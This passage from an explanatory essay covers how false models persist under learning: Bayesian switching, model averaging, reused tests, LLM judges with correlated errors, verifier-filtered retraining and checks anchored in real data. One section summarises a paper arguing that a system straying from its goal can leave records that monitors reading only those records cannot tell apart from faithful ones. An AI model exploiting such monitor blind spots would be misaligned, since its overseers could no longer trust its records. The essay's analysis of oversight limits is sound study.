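Suppose the seller who wrongly believes that price B earns 3 a day also thinks that price A earns 4, 5, 6 or 7, each equally likely. Under a rival model, which is correct, A earns 5 and B earns 8. The seller charges A every day, and the records eventually show that A earns 5. This value had a probability of 1 under the rival model from the start and ¼ under the seller's, so the Bayes factor in the rival's favor approaches 4 but can't exceed it. The seller will eventually switch if the required factor is 3, but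 will never switch if it is 10, however many days the seller charges A.

Ba proves a general version of this result. A false model can survive against every rival only if it contains beliefs that correctly predict everything the learner sees and keep the learner taking the same actions. The initial probability of those beliefs must also exceed 1 divided by the required Bayes factor. If a model's predictions are persistently worse than a rival's, the evidence builds up and the learner eventually switches to the rival, however large the required factor.

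A lower threshold makes it easier to abandon a false model, but also easier to abandon a true one because of random noise. A complex true model is especially vulnerable, because its initial probability is spread over more possibilities. Ba therefore finds that a simple false model can be harder to replace than a true one.

*Which misspecifications persist?* (Fudenberg and Lanzani, 2023) studies a population of learners instead of a single learner. Each generation fits its models to the previous generation's data, and models that lead to better results spread. When a few people start to consider a wider range of explanations, a self-confirming equilibrium always survives, because no new explanation fits the existing data better.

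Errors about the results of actions that people do take are easier to overturn, but a better fit isn't always enough for a new model to spread. If the model corrects one false assumption but keeps another, it can lead people to overadjust and earn less than before, which stops it from spreading. A model that doesn't raise its users' earnings can still help everyone else if those users try something new and others learn from the results. Fudenberg and Lanzani suggest that closed groups of similar people are more likely to keep false beliefs, because their members all act alike and produce less varied data.

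### Gresham's law of model averaging

Considering an additional model can also create an error. *Gresham's Law of Model Averaging* (Cho and Kasa, 2017) shows that a bad model can drive out a good one, much as bad money is said to drive out good. In the paper's example, an asset's price depends partly on its dividends and partly on the future price people expect. The true relationship never changes, but people aren't sure of that.

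For a simple version, suppose that

actual price-to-dividend ratio = 1 + 0.9 × expected ratio.

If people expect a ratio of 10, the ratio is 10. If a few chance events lead them to expect 11, it becomes 10.9, so the data confirm nine-tenths of their mistake. A forecaster who thinks the ratio is constant gives all past data equal weight and gradually returns to 10. One who thinks it keeps changing gives recent data more weight, so the estimate keeps responding to random shocks, and if people follow that forecaster, the ratio does keep changing.

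Cho and Kasa consider a policymaker who averages the two forecasts, weighting each by the probability that its model is right. They prove that the weight on the unstable model eventually approaches 1, however small it was at first. While that weight is low, prices are stable and the unstable model fits slightly worse because it reacts to noise. But eventually a rare run of shocks makes it fit better for a while. The policymaker then gives it more weight, which makes prices less stable and improves its fit further. Without the unstable model, the constant model would have converged to the right answer.

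In a 2016 working paper version, Cho and Kasa calculate that for reasonable settings this nearly doubles the variance of the price. They suggest that testing and selecting a single model may be better than averaging when forecasts influence the data. But in their earlier example a test chose the wrong model, so this approach doesn't always work.

### Tests that miss the error or wear out

Even real data can't reveal an error if they don't include the cases where it matters. No number of days at price A would test the seller's belief about price B. Likewise, in the experiment with planted beliefs, a test drawn from the model's own "at most n" tasks would have missed the faulty counting rule, because almost none of the lists left out the limit.

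The held-out data may also differ from the training data in the wrong respect. In *Belief-Calibrated Optimization* (2026), Chen, Tian and colleagues had a coding agent repeatedly rewrite the program that tells a language model how to approach its tasks. The best program from their method beat the one from a standard method on held-out tasks in simulated phone apps, but this test used the same language model the program had been developed with. The program copied all of the model's notes into every prompt, so when the researchers substituted a wordier model, the prompts grew too long and the program returned nothing on up to 99 of the 372 tasks. At the new model's highest effort setting, the program scored 52 percent, compared with 69 percent for the standard method's program.

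Tests also lose value when developers reuse them to choose between models. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a program on the same 100 tasks, and each version has a 50 percent chance of solving any task. Their scores will typically vary by about 5 points, and the highest will be about 59 percent on average. An acceptance gate that picks the highest score would keep a version that was only lucky. A later version that really solves 55 percent of tasks would then have only an 18 percent chance of beating that score, so reusing a test can also block improvements.

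Chen, Tian and colleagues mention this effect, known as the optimizer's curse, as a reason for the coding agent to keep a written account of how its changes affect the results. The account is meant to help the agent tell real improvements from lucky scores. In their experiments, scores were always lower on the held-out tasks than on the tasks that guided the search. For two memory benchmarks, however, they tried three programs on the held-out tasks and reported the best, and they acknowledge that those scores are best-of-three estimates. With 400 test tasks and three equally good programs, choosing the best would add about 2 percentage points to the reported score.

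### Judges that share the mistake

Developers often use one language model to grade another. This works poorly if both make the same mistakes, as they often seem to. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 349 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent expected if they chose randomly among the wrong answers. On another, with 71 models, they agreed 60 percent of the time, compared with an expected 33 percent.

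Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, because two models that both answer correctly where the key is wrong are counted as making the same error.

For example, suppose a judge answers 80 percent of questions correctly and a weaker model answers 60 percent correctly, all of which the judge also gets right. On the 20 percent that both get wrong, they give the same answer 60 percent of the time. The judge marks these shared mistakes as correct, so the weaker model scores 60 + 12 = 72 percent. If its developer then corrects those mistakes, its true accuracy rises to 72 percent, but the score the judge gives it falls to 60. An acceptance gate that relied on this judge would reject the better model. In practice, Kim and colleagues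 found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially ones from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

Adding more judges may not help much. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. On 98.4 percent of questions, at least one model was right, but the vote didn't identify which one.

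The pattern also appears in predictions about future events. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The paper gives a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If the three models' errors are equally large, averaging their forecasts reduces the error variance by only 15 percent, compared with 67 percent if the errors were independent. Some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising event makes even good forecasters wrong in the same direction.

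The choice of measure affects how serious the problem looks. Kim and colleagues considered only questions that both models got wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) instead takes all cases where at least one model is wrong, and counts how often both give the same wrong answer. This second measure falls if the models tend to fail on different questions, and a developer choosing a judge needs to know whether they do.

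### Retraining on samples that a verifier accepts

A judge can filter a model's training data instead of grading the finished model. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a loop in which a model generates samples, a verifier accepts or rejects each one, and the model trains on the accepted ones. In the paper's mathematical setting, the model's estimates converge to the verifier's belief.

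For example, suppose the true average of some quantity is 10, a model's estimate is 13, and a verifier's estimate is 11. The model generates values that vary around its estimate with a standard deviation of 2. The verifier accepts those within 2 of its own estimate, and the average of the accepted values becomes the model's next estimate. With very many samples, the model's estimate moves from 13 to 11.55, 11.16 and then 11.05. A stricter verifier that accepts only values within 1 of its estimate moves it from 13 to 11.16 and then 11.01. In both cases the model's estimate approaches 11 rather than the true average of 10, and it gets there faster with the stricter verifier.

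The model improves in this case because the verifier is closer to the truth than the model was. If the model had started at the correct value of 10, the first verifier would have moved it to 10.71 in one round and eventually to 11. Yi and colleagues also show that filtering with a biased verifier can still help at first, because it reduces random errors in the model's initial estimate. Later the verifier's bias dominates, so early gains may stop or reverse.

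Their experiments fit this account. They trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the 10% of its images that a verifier rated most realistic. With a verifier trained on 60,000 real images, a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images fell to 21.2, close to the 17.6 for a generator trained directly on all 60,000. Weaker verifiers gave smaller gains or made the generator worse, and retraining without a filter severely degraded the generator.

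In a second experiment, a small language model wrote news summaries, and the filter kept those that shared the most words with human-written ones. The model improved for several rounds and then levelled off, while a model trained without the filter didn't improve. In both experiments, the filter brought information from real data into training that otherwise used the model's own output. A filter that drew only on the model would have added no new information.

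### Checks that refer to the world

A check needs information that could differ depending on whether the model is right. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) states that if a system can leave the same record whether or not it has strayed from its goal, no monitor that reads only the record can always tell the difference, and adding more such monitors doesn't help. In the paper's example, a made-up scientific citation can look just like a real one on the page, so the only way to tell them apart is to search the literature.

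Random assignment provides such information about actions that a model avoids. Suppose a lender refuses a group because it believes that 30 percent would repay, when 70 percent would. If it lent to randomly chosen members, about nine loans would give expected odds of 20 to 1 for the true rate, by the same calculation as for the coin. The choice has to be random because repayments by the most promising applicants would be little evidence about the rest. This is the exploration described earlier, but the lender can use it to test its model even if it never trains on the results.

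Writing down a prediction before the outcome is known prevents a learner from later adjusting its explanation to fit the outcome. Chen, Tian and colleagues tested a method built around this idea. Before each change to the program, the coding agent records which belief it is testing, how the change should work and which tasks should improve. It then runs the program and compares the prediction with the results of individual tasks and with logs of what the program did, ignoring the program's own account of its success. The agent updates its list of beliefs and keeps a permanent history that includes those it has rejected.

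In one run, the agent hypothesized that the language model was losing track of evidence in long tasks. It predicted that having the model answer from a short summary would raise the success rate on those tasks by at least 10 percentage points. The change fixed five tasks but broke four, because the summary sometimes replaced answers that were already right. The agent then used the summary only when the model had given no real answer. This fixed five tasks and broke none, raising the overall success rate from 45 to 57.5 percent.

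Across five benchmarks, this method beat a version without the recorded beliefs by 2 to 15 percentage points on held-out tasks. The smallest difference was about three attempts, in a test with 66 tasks and two attempts at each. In a separate test, a fresh model that read the agent's beliefs predicted the effects of changes better than one that read nothing or one that read a version with false conclusions. This suggests the beliefs themselves contained useful information.

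Recording a prediction beforehand is not an adequate check if the model also produces the outcome. The coin forecaster could write down "70 percent heads" before every simulation and be right every time. Chen, Tian and colleagues' method works as a check because the benchmarks determine which tasks succeed.

### Reporting, blocking and correcting

A check can find an error without changing the model. Suppose someone tests the coin forecaster on real tosses every round and reports a loss of 0.780, but the forecaster keeps refitting to simulated tosses alone. Its belief stays at 0.7, even though the report correctly shows that something is wrong.

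An acceptance gate can change the outcome because it controls which updates take effect, but it can only select from the models it receives. If the forecaster simulates a very large number of tosses, every refit gives 0.7 again, so a gate that tests on real tosses still has no better model to accept.

With only ten simulated tosses per round, the refits vary by chance, and about a third of them are closer to 0.5 than the current belief of 0.7. A gate with enough real tosses to compare them reliably would accept the closer refits and reject the others. The belief would reach 0.5 after about six rounds on average and stay there. The forecaster never trains on a real toss, but the real tosses still correct it by determining which random changes it keeps.

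If the gate tests on a large number of simulated tosses instead, it rejects every change. Without a gate, nothing would have corrected the error, but the belief would have drifted by chance. The gate, which the developer added as a safeguard, now keeps the belief at the wrong value of 0.7.

Training on real tosses corrects the belief more directly, since it doesn't depend on a good guess arising by chance. But once the forecaster has fitted its estimate to those tosses, they are no longer an independent test of it. A developer with limited outside data therefore has to decide how much to use for training and how much to save for testing.
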